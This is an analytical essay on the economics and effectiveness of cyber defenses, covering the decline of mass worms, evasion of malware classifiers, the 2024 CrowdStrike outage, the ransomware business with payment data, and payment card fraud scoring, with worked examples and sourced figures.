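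Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about whether behavior monitoring can be perfect, but they identify more or less the same difficulty. Cohen argued that perfect detection by behavior is also impossible, because a virus uses the same services as legitimate programs. A compiler, for example, is supposed to write new programs. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that intervenes while a program runs could not be perfect, because it can stop a harmful action without predicting it. But he grants that somebody would first have to define harmful actions precisely without also forbidding useful ones.

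### The decline of mass worms

Between 2000 and 2004, a series of worms disrupted computers around the world. ILOVEYOU (2000) arrived as an email attachment that people had to open. Code Red (2001), Slammer and Blaster (both 2003) and Sasser (2004) spread without any action by the user, through flaws in software that accepted connections from the network. Such outbreaks then became much rarer, although Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008 and WannaCry spread ransomware worldwide in 2017.

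Antivirus software was badly placed to stop the fastest worms. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes, far less time than a vendor needed to analyze a sample and distribute a signature. It also existed only in memory, so programs that scanned files could not detect it. Six months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited, but many administrators had not installed it.

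Three other changes made computers harder to infect in the first place. Automatic updates fixed known flaws without the owner having to act. Firewalls blocked connections that the computer had not requested, so a worm could not reach a flawed program even on an unpatched machine. Microsoft turned the Windows firewall on by default in August 2004, with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Newer versions of Windows ran fewer programs that accepted outside connections, and protected memory in ways that made break-ins less likely to work.

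A little arithmetic shows why such defaults can have a large effect. A worm keeps spreading if each infected machine infects more than one other, and

new infections per machine = addresses it tries before cleanup × share of addresses that are reachable and vulnerable.

Suppose an infected machine tries 10,000 addresses before it is cleaned, and 1 in 2,000 belongs to a reachable, vulnerable machine. It infects five others, and the outbreak grows. If updates and firewalls protect 90% of the vulnerable machines, it infects half a machine on average, and the outbreak dies out before reaching most of the machines that are still unprotected. Antivirus software mainly shortens the time before cleanup, which reduces the number of addresses each infected machine tries. Halving that time alone would leave 2.5 new infections per machine, and the worm would still spread. Much faster cleanup would stop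 it, but could hardly be fast enough for a worm that spreads as quickly as Slammer did.

Antivirus software probably did more against email worms than against other worms, because email worms arrive as files and pass through mail servers that can scan them. It also cleaned up infected machines. Large worm outbreaks declined partly because attackers' motives changed. Criminals who earn money from infected computers want the infections to go unnoticed, and a worm that jams the internet attracts attention. The Storm and Rustock botnets grew after the large outbreaks had declined.

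This division of credit is based on mechanism and timing, because good measurements are scarce. Edwards (2016) complains in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity* that most security interventions are never systematically evaluated at large scale, and that a few extreme cases dominate security data, which makes it hard to tell an intervention's effect from chance. He modeled ten years of spam data and found that botnet takedowns often failed to reduce spam worldwide, which is a reason for caution about crediting Rustock's seizure with the drop that followed. If changes to default settings were the main reason worms declined, then the largest visible success against mass malware owed little to better classifiers. It depended on a rich defender, since only Microsoft could change the settings on hundreds of millions of computers.

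### What detection tests leave out

Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST run each product on a fixed collection of malicious and harmless files, then publish its detection rate and number of false positives. Leading products usually detect more than 99% of the malware. But the collection can contain only malware that somebody has already found, so the detection rate doesn't measure how much of all malware in circulation a product would catch. Ponte and colleagues note that these tests also don't compare how much computing power the products need or how well they detect files that attackers have altered to evade them.

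A 2017 experiment suggests how much the second omission matters. The security company Endgame and researchers at the University of Virginia built a program that automatically altered malware without breaking it. According to The Register's *In the red corner*, about 16% of 200 altered files got past a machine-learning detector. After the researchers retrained the detector on those files, the evasion rate for a new batch fell by half.

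The percentage counts different files, not downloads of the same file, so The Register was wrong to reason that a million downloads of such malware might infect 160,000 computers. An attacker who can test files in advance would release only one that passes, and it would then get past every copy of the same detector until the vendor noticed. At a 16% success rate, he needs about six attempts on average to find such a file. Retraining cut the rate to 8%, which raised the average to about twelve, but the attempts were automatic and took few resources. A cloud classifier hinders him more than retraining does, because every test also gives the defender information.

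*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 malware classifiers trained on the same Windows files. It tested them on files collected five years later, and on malware altered by anywhere from a few bytes to several megabytes. The classifiers that did best overall used features chosen by experts, such as which system functions a program calls. Most of the deep neural networks, a newer approach that learns directly from a file's raw bytes, matched them just after training but did worse as malware changed over the years and when files were altered.

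These were standalone classifiers, but commercial products have several layers. Ponte and colleagues built a three-stage system modeled on commercial ones to study the layers together. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively. Sending fewer files to the stages that require more computing saved computation with little loss of accuracy on ordinary malware, but made the system easier to evade. The researchers had no effective technique for disguising malware from the behavior stage, and attacked only the earlier stages. This is encouraging for defenders, although a lack of published techniques is weak evidence that criminals have none.

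### Accuracy against robustness

A detector that catches nearly all ordinary malware can still be easy to trick, and making it harder to trick may make it perform worse on ordinary files. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes this as a trade-off between *accuracy*, which is performance on ordinary files, and *robustness*, which is performance on files designed to deceive the detector.

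The trade-off arises because a classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict. Hoffman's example is an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its training pictures of wolves contain snow. Anyone can fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Engineers can train it to ignore snow, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, because snow was a useful clue. Researchers found the same weakness in a commercial antivirus product. Its classifier had learned to associate certain character sequences with harmless files. When the researchers added those sequences to malware, it passed as harmless.

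An invented example shows when robustness is worth the price. Detector A catches 99% of ordinary malware and 10% of disguised malware. Detector B catches 95% of ordinary malware and 80% of disguised malware. B therefore gives up 4 percentage points on ordinary malware to gain 70 on disguised malware, and it catches more overall when the disguised share exceeds

4 / (4 + 70) ≈ 5%.

If 1% of malware is disguised, antivirus program A catches 98% of all malware and program B catches 95%. If 20% is disguised, A catches 81% and B catches 92%. Attackers decide how much malware to disguise. While few of them do so, a vendor does best with A, and A will score higher in tests on ordinary malware. But the more computers A protects, the more an attacker gains by learning to deceive it.

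Hoffman argues that a vendor with many customers mostly faces opportunistic criminals and may tune its classifiers against them, which can leave a government network using the same product exposed to a sophisticated attacker. Attackers can also manipulate the shared data that makes the classifiers effective. Antivirus companies pool samples on VirusTotal, and Hoffman mentions a reported case in which somebody uploaded mutated ransomware there, possibly to mislead the classifiers that learn from it. Spammers similarly manipulated Yahoo's data by voting for their own mail.

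How much this matters in practice is disputed. Hoffman reports that vendors generally do not regard attacks on their classifiers as a major threat, because other layers of defense catch the disguised file and because heavy alteration can break the malware. Vendors can also build a classifier that counts only signs of malice, so that adding harmless-looking material to a file cannot lower its score. Microsoft was using three such classifiers by 2021, though this design is less accurate overall. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that other design choices may remove the risk without any loss of accuracy. Both arguments rely on something other than a smarter classifier, and both are more convincing for mass malware than for a targeted attack, where the attacker may need to get past the defense only once.

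### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer failures on record, with no attacker involved. Its program Falcon monitors behavior on customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can see and block almost anything, but where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends Falcon new detection rules over the internet to respond to new attacks without reinstalling the program.

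CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a set of rules that could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, although Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the mismatch did no harm and the tests missed it. A new rule on July 19 required Falcon to check the twenty-first value. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages, which would have revealed the fault on a few machines first. The company notes that such rules are separate from Falcon's AI models, so a classifier error did not cause the crash.

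CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million computers in that time. Technicians had to repair the machines by hand, and about 99% of Falcon installations were back online by July 29.

Fewer than one Windows machine in a hundred crashed, but many of them belonged to organizations that other people depend on. Fortune (2024) reports that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500 and cost them $5.4 billion, or $43.6 million per affected company (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). That total excludes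 Microsoft, smaller firms and companies outside the United States. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Estimates of the insured losses ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion, so the companies bore most of the cost themselves.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by checking whether their systems still responded over the internet. Disruptions coincided with the update at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to health records, medical images and fetal monitors. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, though about 8% were down for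 more than two days. The researchers could not tell from outside whether staff had found ways to keep working.

Cohen had argued in 1984 that users should run a variety of defenses, because a single virus could defeat them all if they were identical. The CrowdStrike outage showed that a defender's mistake can also spread through identical defenses. Yet large vendors are attractive partly because they see so much data and can update every customer at once. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to small groups of machines first and lets customers choose when to receive them, so some computers get protection against a new attack later than others.

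## Ransomware

Defenders have outspent ransomware gangs by even more than they outspent spammers, with worse results. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Many attackers also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some no longer encrypt them at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a Gartner projection that organizations would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. Ransomware gangs received about $820 million that year, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

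On those figures, defenders spent about $260 for each dollar of ransom, compared with $20 to $30 for each dollar that spammers earned. The $213 billion pays for protection against every kind of attack, so the true ratio is lower. Even if only a tenth of it went toward stopping ransomware, the ratio is 26 to 1. Despite this spending, the gangs earned nearly four times as much as in 2019.

### How the business works

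The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers, but Murphy and Stone estimate that it earned only about $250,000 in ransom. The gangs that earn large sums have people carry out the attack inside the victim's network. They get in with a stolen password, through an unpatched flaw or by tricking an employee, then move from machine to machine until they find files worth stealing or encrypting.

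In the second quarter of 2026, intruders moved between machines in 76% of the cases in Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, which advises extortion victims, says the intruders favored the remote-access programs that administrators use. It is therefore hard to decide how strict a monitor should be, because one strict enough to stop the intruders would also lock out the victim's own staff. Members of one gang, Silent Ransom, walked into law offices posing as IT support and copied files from the computers there.

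Ransomware criminals divide the work. Access brokers break into networks and sell the access. Developers write the ransomware and lend it to *affiliates*, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom. This arrangement lets a small group run a large operation. Leaked chats described in Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) show that about nine people formed the core of The Gentlemen, one of the three largest gangs.

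Victims pay in cryptocurrency, and Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the reported transactions in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a report by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Three banks handled nearly all the payments in the spam trade, but a ransomware gang doesn't need a bank to receive a ransom. The gangs still use cryptocurrency exchanges to launder the money, which gives the police one place to apply pressure.

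Downtime can cost a victim much more than the ransom. Coveware (now Coveware by Veeam) compares two casino operators that gangs attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage.

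### What one success is worth

The spammer in the earlier break-even example netted $50 from a sale. The median ransom paid by Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000, or 3,000 times as much. Suppose a gang gets into networks by email, at the spam trade's retail price of $80 per million messages. Suppose also that it spends $50,000 on labor inside networks for each ransom it collects, including work on victims who refuse to pay.

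| | Spam | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Income per success | $50 | $150,000 |
| Labor inside networks per success | $0 | $50,000 |
| Left to spend on messages | $50 | $100,000 |
| Messages per success at break-even | 625,000 | 1.25 billion |

To make the gang unprofitable, a filter would have to let through 2,000 times fewer messages than one that barely makes the spammer unprofitable. Chainalysis gives a lower median ransom for 2025, about $60,000. After the same labor costs, the gang would have $10,000 left to spend on messages, still 200 times what the spammer can spend.

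At the same high block rate, ransomware also does more harm than spam. A spam message that gets past the filter wastes a few seconds of someone's time, while Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware incident at $1.7 million.

Labor limits ransomware more than it limits spam. Spam is a *scalable attack*, which is automated and whose cost barely rises with the number of targets. Most ransomware that makes a profit relies on *targeted attacks*, which take separate effort for each victim, and an intruder can work in only a limited number of networks at once.

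### Payments and incidents by year

| Year | Ransom payments worldwide (Chainalysis) | Incidents in reports to FinCEN | Share of Coveware's cases that ended in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million | – | 77% |
| 2020 | $905 million | – | 70% |
| 2021 | $983 million | 1,403 | 49% |
| 2022 | $567 million | 1,206 | 41% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 1,512 | 37% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 1,476 | 30% |
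| 2025 | $820 million | – | 24% |

The payment totals through 2023 are Chainalysis figures reported by CPO Magazine. Coveware's yearly averages are undated, but the last two match its quarterly figures for 2024 and 2025, so the series presumably begins in 2019.

Chainalysis can count only payments to addresses it has linked to criminals, and it keeps finding more of them, so the newest year's total always looks too low at first. It first put the 2021 total at $602 million, then at $766 million, as Schneier notes in *Ransomware Payments Are Down*, and later at $983 million. Chainalysis expects its 2025 figure to reach or exceed $900 million, which would turn the apparent fall between 2024 and 2025 into a slight rise. The fall from 2023 to 2024 is more certain, because FinCEN's separate data also show payments dropping by a third, from $1.1 billion to $734 million. FinCEN's figures come from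 financial institutions' reports of suspicious activity and include some attempted payments that were not completed.

Counts of attacks are weaker evidence. Gangs pressure victims by naming them on *leak sites*. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports that these sites listed nearly 8,000 victims in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. Some of the claims are false, and the incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied other gangs' lists. Inflated lists also lower the apparent share of victims who pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimate that this share fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. Yet a year earlier, Chainalysis's *35% Year-over-Year Decrease in Ransomware Payments* had put the 2024 share at less than half. The slower decline that Coveware reports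 is more believable, though the company warns that its cases are not a representative sample.

The claim that losses kept growing despite defensive spending is only partly right. Ransom payments quadrupled in 2020, when the pandemic pushed companies into remote work. They have risen and fallen since, and the 2025 total is somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021. But ransom payments leave out most of the damage, including nearly all of Jaguar Land Rover's, and no source here measures total damage year by year.

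### Why payments fell in some years

Ransomware payments fell by about 40% in 2022. Chainalysis partly attributed the fall to the war in Ukraine, which led some criminals to turn to political attacks, according to IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. Schneier points out that attacks fell by less than payments did, which suggests that more victims were refusing to pay.

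Police action probably had more to do with the fall in 2024. American authorities disrupted the BlackCat gang, also known as ALPHV, in December 2023, and British and American authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. The two gangs had received about $650 million of the $2.1 billion in FinCEN's three-year data. Payments to LockBit then fell by about 79% between the first and second halves of 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands*). Police action wasn't the only cause, since BlackCat's leaders also appear to have run off with the proceeds of a large attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical-payments company.

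Like the Rustock botnet, these gangs were easier to disrupt because they handled so much of the ransomware business. Many smaller groups have since replaced them, as many as 85 by some analysts' counts. Individuals and very small groups made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. Seizing one gang's servers therefore achieves less than it used to.

Backups reduce payments because a company that can restore its files doesn't need to pay for the decryption key. Arete attributes part of the decline to backups and to security software that stops intruders before they finish. The software's contribution is evidence for better classifiers. But backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen data, and gangs have shifted toward theft.

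Refusal is the main defense against that threat. When police seized LockBit's systems, they found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete in return for ransoms. Such discoveries have made victims doubt that paying helps. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of all victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, as did 15% of those who had suffered only data theft. Both were record lows. Refusing to pay makes the next intrusion less profitable, though it doesn't prevent the current one. A few large payments can undo much of that gain. The average ransom in Coveware's data nearly tripled that quarter, to $1.88 million, mainly because Silent Ransom extorted law firms.

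### Why weak defenses often went unpunished

Murphy and Stone argue that comparisons of total attack and defense spending don't reflect the situation of most organizations. A few "leading-edge" companies, such as Google, can hire security researchers and repair flaws quickly. "Trailing-edge" organizations run old software, employ few security staff and leave known flaws unrepaired. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password.

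Many such organizations have escaped serious attack anyway. Murphy and Stone think this is because vulnerable companies far outnumber skilled criminals, and because the threat of arrest deters some people who could attack them. A company that has never suffered an attack sees little reason to spend more on security.

Small organizations have some accidental protection from targeted ransomware because breaking into them can cost more than the expected ransom. Cheap AI labor will probably remove that protection by making targeted attacks scalable. In an invented example, one attack in twenty on small clinics ends in a $20,000 ransom payment, so an attack is worth $1,000 on average. If each intrusion takes $3,000 of skilled labor, a gang that wants a profit leaves the clinics alone, however poor their security. If an AI system can do the work for $100, the clinics become worth attacking even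 though their defenses haven't changed.

Murphy and Stone add that AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks, and that it may hide the habits and reused tools that help investigators identify gangs. If it does, it would weaken the police work that helped reduce ransom payments in 2024.

Their forecast assumes that criminals can get capable models without effective safeguards. Early evidence is mixed. According to the security firm Darkweb IQ, the average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of automation and AI-assisted tools. More break-ins and a glut of stolen passwords also pushed the price down. Claimed victims rose by half in 2025, but total payments barely changed, so gangs seem to be carrying out more attacks for about the same income. A later section covers cases in which AI systems ran intrusions themselves.

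### The delay between a patch and its installation

When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Each machine is then at greater risk until its owner installs the patch. Microsoft released the patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, and code for exploiting the flaw became public about a month later. The attack still caused more than $4 billion in losses.

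The 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, shows why an organization can fail to patch a flaw in time even after a warning. In March of that year, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers began exploiting the flaw there in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. The attackers were Chinese state hackers, not a ransomware gang, but a gang could have entered the same way. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

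AI shortens the time defenders have to patch their software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the flaws' public descriptions and the software's code history. A two-week patching policy would be far too slow against an attacker who could do this routinely. But installing every patch immediately is also risky, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

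### Are the defenses bad or merely missing?

A defender of the argument from past successes can reply that the known defenses against ransomware work, but victims failed to use them. Equifax had a patch available, and many victims could have required two-factor authentication or kept better backups. Sophos found that 46% of organizations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 250. Coveware also finds that smaller companies are more likely to suffer break-ins through unpatched flaws and insecure remote access.

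This reply explains many of the losses, but the gap between 46% and 34% is modest, and the larger organizations still stopped fewer than half of the attacks. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of Coveware's cases. They tend to face attackers who trick staff into granting access, which software patches don't prevent.

The reply also concedes that a rich defender's technology helps only where somebody installs it. A Gmail user gets a better spam filter without doing anything, and Microsoft could turn on the Windows firewall for millions of customers at once. Nobody can do the same for a hospital's old, custom-built software. Murphy and Stone expect AI to help with some of this work, such as finding forgotten servers like the one at Equifax. They think AI monitoring of networks could eventually give defenders a decisive advantage. But every organization's network is different,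 and fitting new tools to it can take months or years, while an attacker can start using a better model the day he gets it.

Organizations also have too little reason to hurry, because patients, customers and suppliers bear part of the damage. Murphy and Stone therefore want governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, and to subsidize security audits for small firms without their own experts.

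## Payment card fraud detection

The companies that defend card payments bear much of the loss when a fraud succeeds, so they have a stronger reason to act than most ransomware victims. They also control the route every card payment takes. Card fraud here means using someone's card, or just its number, without permission. The next section covers scams in which criminals trick people into making payments themselves.

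### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer pays £60 for a pair of shoes. The shop's terminal reads the card and sends a request to the shop's bank, which passes it to a card network such as Visa. The network forwards it to the bank that issued the card, called the *issuer*. The issuer approves or refuses the payment, and its answer returns by the same route within a second or two. The money moves later, so refusing a fraudulent payment prevents the loss.

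Visa computes a fraud score while a payment request crosses its network. A model checks the hundreds of pieces of data in the request for more than 500 clues, according to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*. This takes about a millisecond, according to Visa (2019). The account's history is a major part of the score, Dark Reading reports, and the model can use up to two years of it, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*. A £60 shoe purchase might therefore get a low score if the cardholder often buys shoes, and a high one if the card has just paid for six gift cards in another country.

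Visa sends the score to the issuer, which can approve the payment, refuse it, or contact the customer. Many issuers also run their own models, which can use information that Visa lacks, such as a recent change of address. Visa (2024) claims to score 65,000 payments a second.

As with cloud-based antivirus, criminals find it hard to experiment, because they can test a stolen card number only by attempting a payment, which the network records.

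### From fixed rules to learned models

In the early 1990s, Mellon Bank flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. A customer on vacation could easily trigger this rule, and it would miss a thief who made three large purchases. American Banker's 1993 article *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reports that staff looked into as many as 1,000 flagged transactions a day, called about 150 cardholders, and found one fraud a week.

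Mellon then installed a neural network, a classifier made of many simple connected units. Seven months later, its staff were making about 120 calls and finding four frauds a day. The number of calls per fraud had fallen from about 1,050 to 30. Most of the frauds they caught had fairly low scores, so a bank that acted only on the highest scores would have missed them. By February 1990, Chase also had software that learned to detect card fraud, judging by an article title in a patent's reference list on uspto.report.

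A competing system, Falcon, combined two models. One learned from the fraud records of all the banks that used Falcon, and the other from the individual cardholder's habits. A bank could thus benefit from other banks' experience of fraud. Falcon cost between $250,000 and $2 million and typically paid for itself within a year, according to its maker, HNC, and fraud officials at banks. Colonial National Bank reported cutting losses from counterfeit cards and cards that never reached their owners by up to 50%.

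Banks and vendors reported these gains without a comparison group, and Mellon's best-known figure, a 40% cut in losses for 1993, was a forecast. But the fall in calls per fraud is too large to dismiss, and chip cards can't explain it because American shops did not yet accept them. Mellon's experience is fairly good evidence that a better classifier reduces fraud when everything else stays the same.

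Later improvements have been smaller, and Visa has measured most of them itself. American Banker's *Visa Adds More Risk Models To Its Fraud-Risk Authorization System* reports an upgrade that ran more models at once on each payment. Visa said the upgrade improved risk detection by 29% overall and by 122% for high-risk payments, mainly cross-border ones.

Visa's *TransactionGPT* (2025) applies the method behind chatbots to payments. Its model learns to predict the next purchase on an account, including the time, amount and merchant, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word in a text. It picks the right merchant out of three million about a third of the time. The researchers also train it on labeled examples of abnormal payments. It beat the model Visa was already using by 22% on a measure of anomaly detection. Visa keeps that measure secret, so nobody outside can convert the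 gain into money saved. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Visa model, which adds signals from the network itself, such as the codes that issuers send back.

Visa's advantage with TransactionGPT comes much more from its position in the payment system than from its computing budget. Training the best version took only 480 hours of graphics processor time, or about $1,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, though the researchers' salaries and failed experiments would cost far more. A criminal gang could afford the computing, but it could not get the 100 million sequences of real payments on which Visa trained the model, or the roughly 400 input features that Visa's engineers had built for this task. Simpler versions without those features did about 90% worse than Visa's existing model.

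### When to refuse a payment

A score is useful only if the issuer knows how high it must be to justify a refusal. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the issuer approves a fraud, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving the payment costs *pL* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The issuer should therefore refuse when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

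If a fraud costs $200 and a wrongful refusal costs $20, the cheapest policy is to refuse payments whose probability of fraud is at least 20/220, or about 9%. For payments right at that threshold, the issuer refuses ten honest customers for every thief it stops.

Reaching a 9% probability of fraud takes strong evidence because fraud is so rare. In *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp put fraud at one transaction in a thousand and concluded that accuracy below 99.9% was unacceptable. But accuracy is a poor target, since a bank that approves every payment reaches 99.9% and catches no fraud. Fraud is even rarer in the European Economic Area (the European Union plus three neighbors), where about 17 million of 111 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or one in 6,500, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority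 and the European Central Bank. To raise the odds of fraud from 1 in 6,500 to the 1-to-10 odds of the 9% threshold, the clues in a payment must together be about 650 times as common in fraud as in honest spending.

The threshold also depends on the size of the payment. If *C* stays at $20, the issuer should refuse a $2,000 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 1%, but a $20 payment only when it exceeds 50%. A thief is therefore less likely to be refused if he keeps his purchases small. The average fraudulent card payment in the European data was only €76, and the EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may keep amounts low to avoid detection.

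Issuers can also take the milder step of asking the customer for a passcode. Suppose this costs $1 in annoyance and stops 80% of frauds. For a $200 payment with probability *p* of being fraudulent, asking is worthwhile when 0.8 × 200 × *p* > (1 − *p*) × 1, or when *p* exceeds about 0.6%. The issuer can therefore ask for a passcode on many payments that would not be worth refusing.

The weak point in all these calculations is *C*. Banks count their fraud losses, but they have no record of whether a refused customer was honest unless he complains. A survey that Visa cites found that 51% of wrongly refused cardholders paid the same merchant with another card, so the merchant kept the sale while the issuer lost its fee and possibly the customer. In the other cases, the merchant may have lost the sale as well. American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats* reports that half of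 merchants experience wrongful refusals, according to the payment company Adyen, but this figure doesn't show how many payments or how much money they involve. Visa claims that its scoring prevents $28 billion of fraud a year, but there is no comparable total for the honest spending it refused.

### Who pays for a miss

In the United States, federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and the card networks usually waive even that. UK Finance, the British banking association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. Under network rules, the issuer has traditionally paid for fraud in shops and the merchant for fraud online, where the issuer takes the money back after the merchant has shipped the goods.

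These rules explain why Mellon bought a neural network. A system costing up to $2 million can pay for itself in a year only if the bank would otherwise have borne the losses. In the formula, the issuer's *L* includes only the losses it is liable for. If the merchant bears the entire loss, the issuer's *L* is close to zero, its threshold rises toward 100%, and it has little financial reason to refuse any transaction.

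Online merchants therefore run their own checks, with their own values of *L* and *C*. A shop that paid $180 for a camera and sells it for $200 loses $180 if the buyer is a thief and $20 of profit if it turns away an honest buyer. It should refuse the order when the probability of fraud exceeds 10%. A company selling a $200 software license loses little more than fees when a thief downloads a copy, so it can accept much riskier orders.

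Card networks also used liability to spread new technology. Under rules that took effect in Britain in 2005 and in the United States in October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card falls on the merchant or the bank that issued the card, whichever has not adopted chips. A shop that kept its old terminal had to start paying for fraud that issuers used to cover. Online, a merchant who lets the issuer verify the customer's identity can usually pass the loss from fraud to the issuer.

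Customers are less well protected in some places than these rules suggest. In the EEA, they bore 38% of card-fraud losses in 2024, and their share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The EBA and ECB say this variation may reflect differences in liability rules and in how easily customers can get their money back. Banks have less to gain from a better classifier where customers bear most of the losses.

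### Fraud per $100 spent

British card fraud fell from 8.4 pence per £100 of spending in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025, according to UK Finance. The rates in between need some caution, because the 2018 rate of 7.0 pence, combined with that year's peak in losses, implausibly implies that card spending jumped by about 40% in 2018 and fell by almost a quarter in 2019. The rates and losses are much more consistent from 2021 onward.

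Worldwide, card fraud cost 6.43 cents per $100 spent in 2024, down from 6.58 cents in 2023, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) in the Nilson Report, a trade publication that surveys the card industry. In the EEA, the 2024 rate was 3.3 cents per €100 spent, and it has hardly changed since late 2022. These sources define fraud and spending differently, so small gaps between their rates mean little.

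David Robertson, publisher of the Nilson Report, says AI has given the industry its best fraud-fighting models ever and that criminals no longer outpace defenders. A 2% fall in the fraud rate is modest support for that claim. The Nilson Report also lists PINs, chips, encryption and tokenization (replacing the card number with a substitute that is useless elsewhere) among the defenses that lowered the rate.

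The United States accounted for 26% of the world's card spending in 2024 but 42% of the fraud losses. It lost about 10 cents per $100 spent, twice the average for the rest of the world. The Nilson Report links the higher losses to the popularity of online shopping in the United States and to scams that get people to reveal their card details.

The Nilson Report projects that worldwide losses will reach $48.5 billion in 2034, 45% more than in 2024, even as the loss rate falls to about 5.7 cents per $100 of card volume. FICO's *Card Fraud Losses Hit New High* puts European losses at a record €1.69 billion, though FICO now sells Falcon and has an interest in alarming figures. The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* identifies AI agents that shop on a cardholder's behalf as a new complication. Models trained on human shopping habits may be less able to distinguish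 these agents from thieves.

### Chips and the move online

The magnetic stripe on an older card provides the same data for every payment. Criminals can copy the data with a device hidden in a cash machine and write it onto a blank card. A chip stores a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each payment. The issuer can check the code, and a thief who records it can't reuse it. But an online purchase normally requires only the details printed on the card, so the chip gives no protection there.

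UK Finance says that counterfeit fraud on British cards has fallen continuously since 2008 and attributes this to chips, in Britain and then abroad. Its yearly series starts in 2016, about a decade after British shops adopted chips, so it covers only the later spread of chips abroad. Criminals mostly use counterfeit British cards where shops still accept the magnetic stripe, and after October 2015 American shops had a strong reason to stop accepting it. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell 87%, from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2021, and were still £4.7 million in 2025. No classifier is known to have nearly eliminated a type of fraud.

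Card fraud is now concentrated in remote purchases, mostly online, where chips don't help. These purchases accounted for 70% of British card-fraud losses in 2016 and 71% in 2025, so most of the shift had already happened by 2016. In the EEA in 2024, remote purchases made up about 28% of card spending but 83% of the fraud. Fraud amounted to 9.1 cents per €100 spent remotely and 0.7 cents per €100 spent in person.

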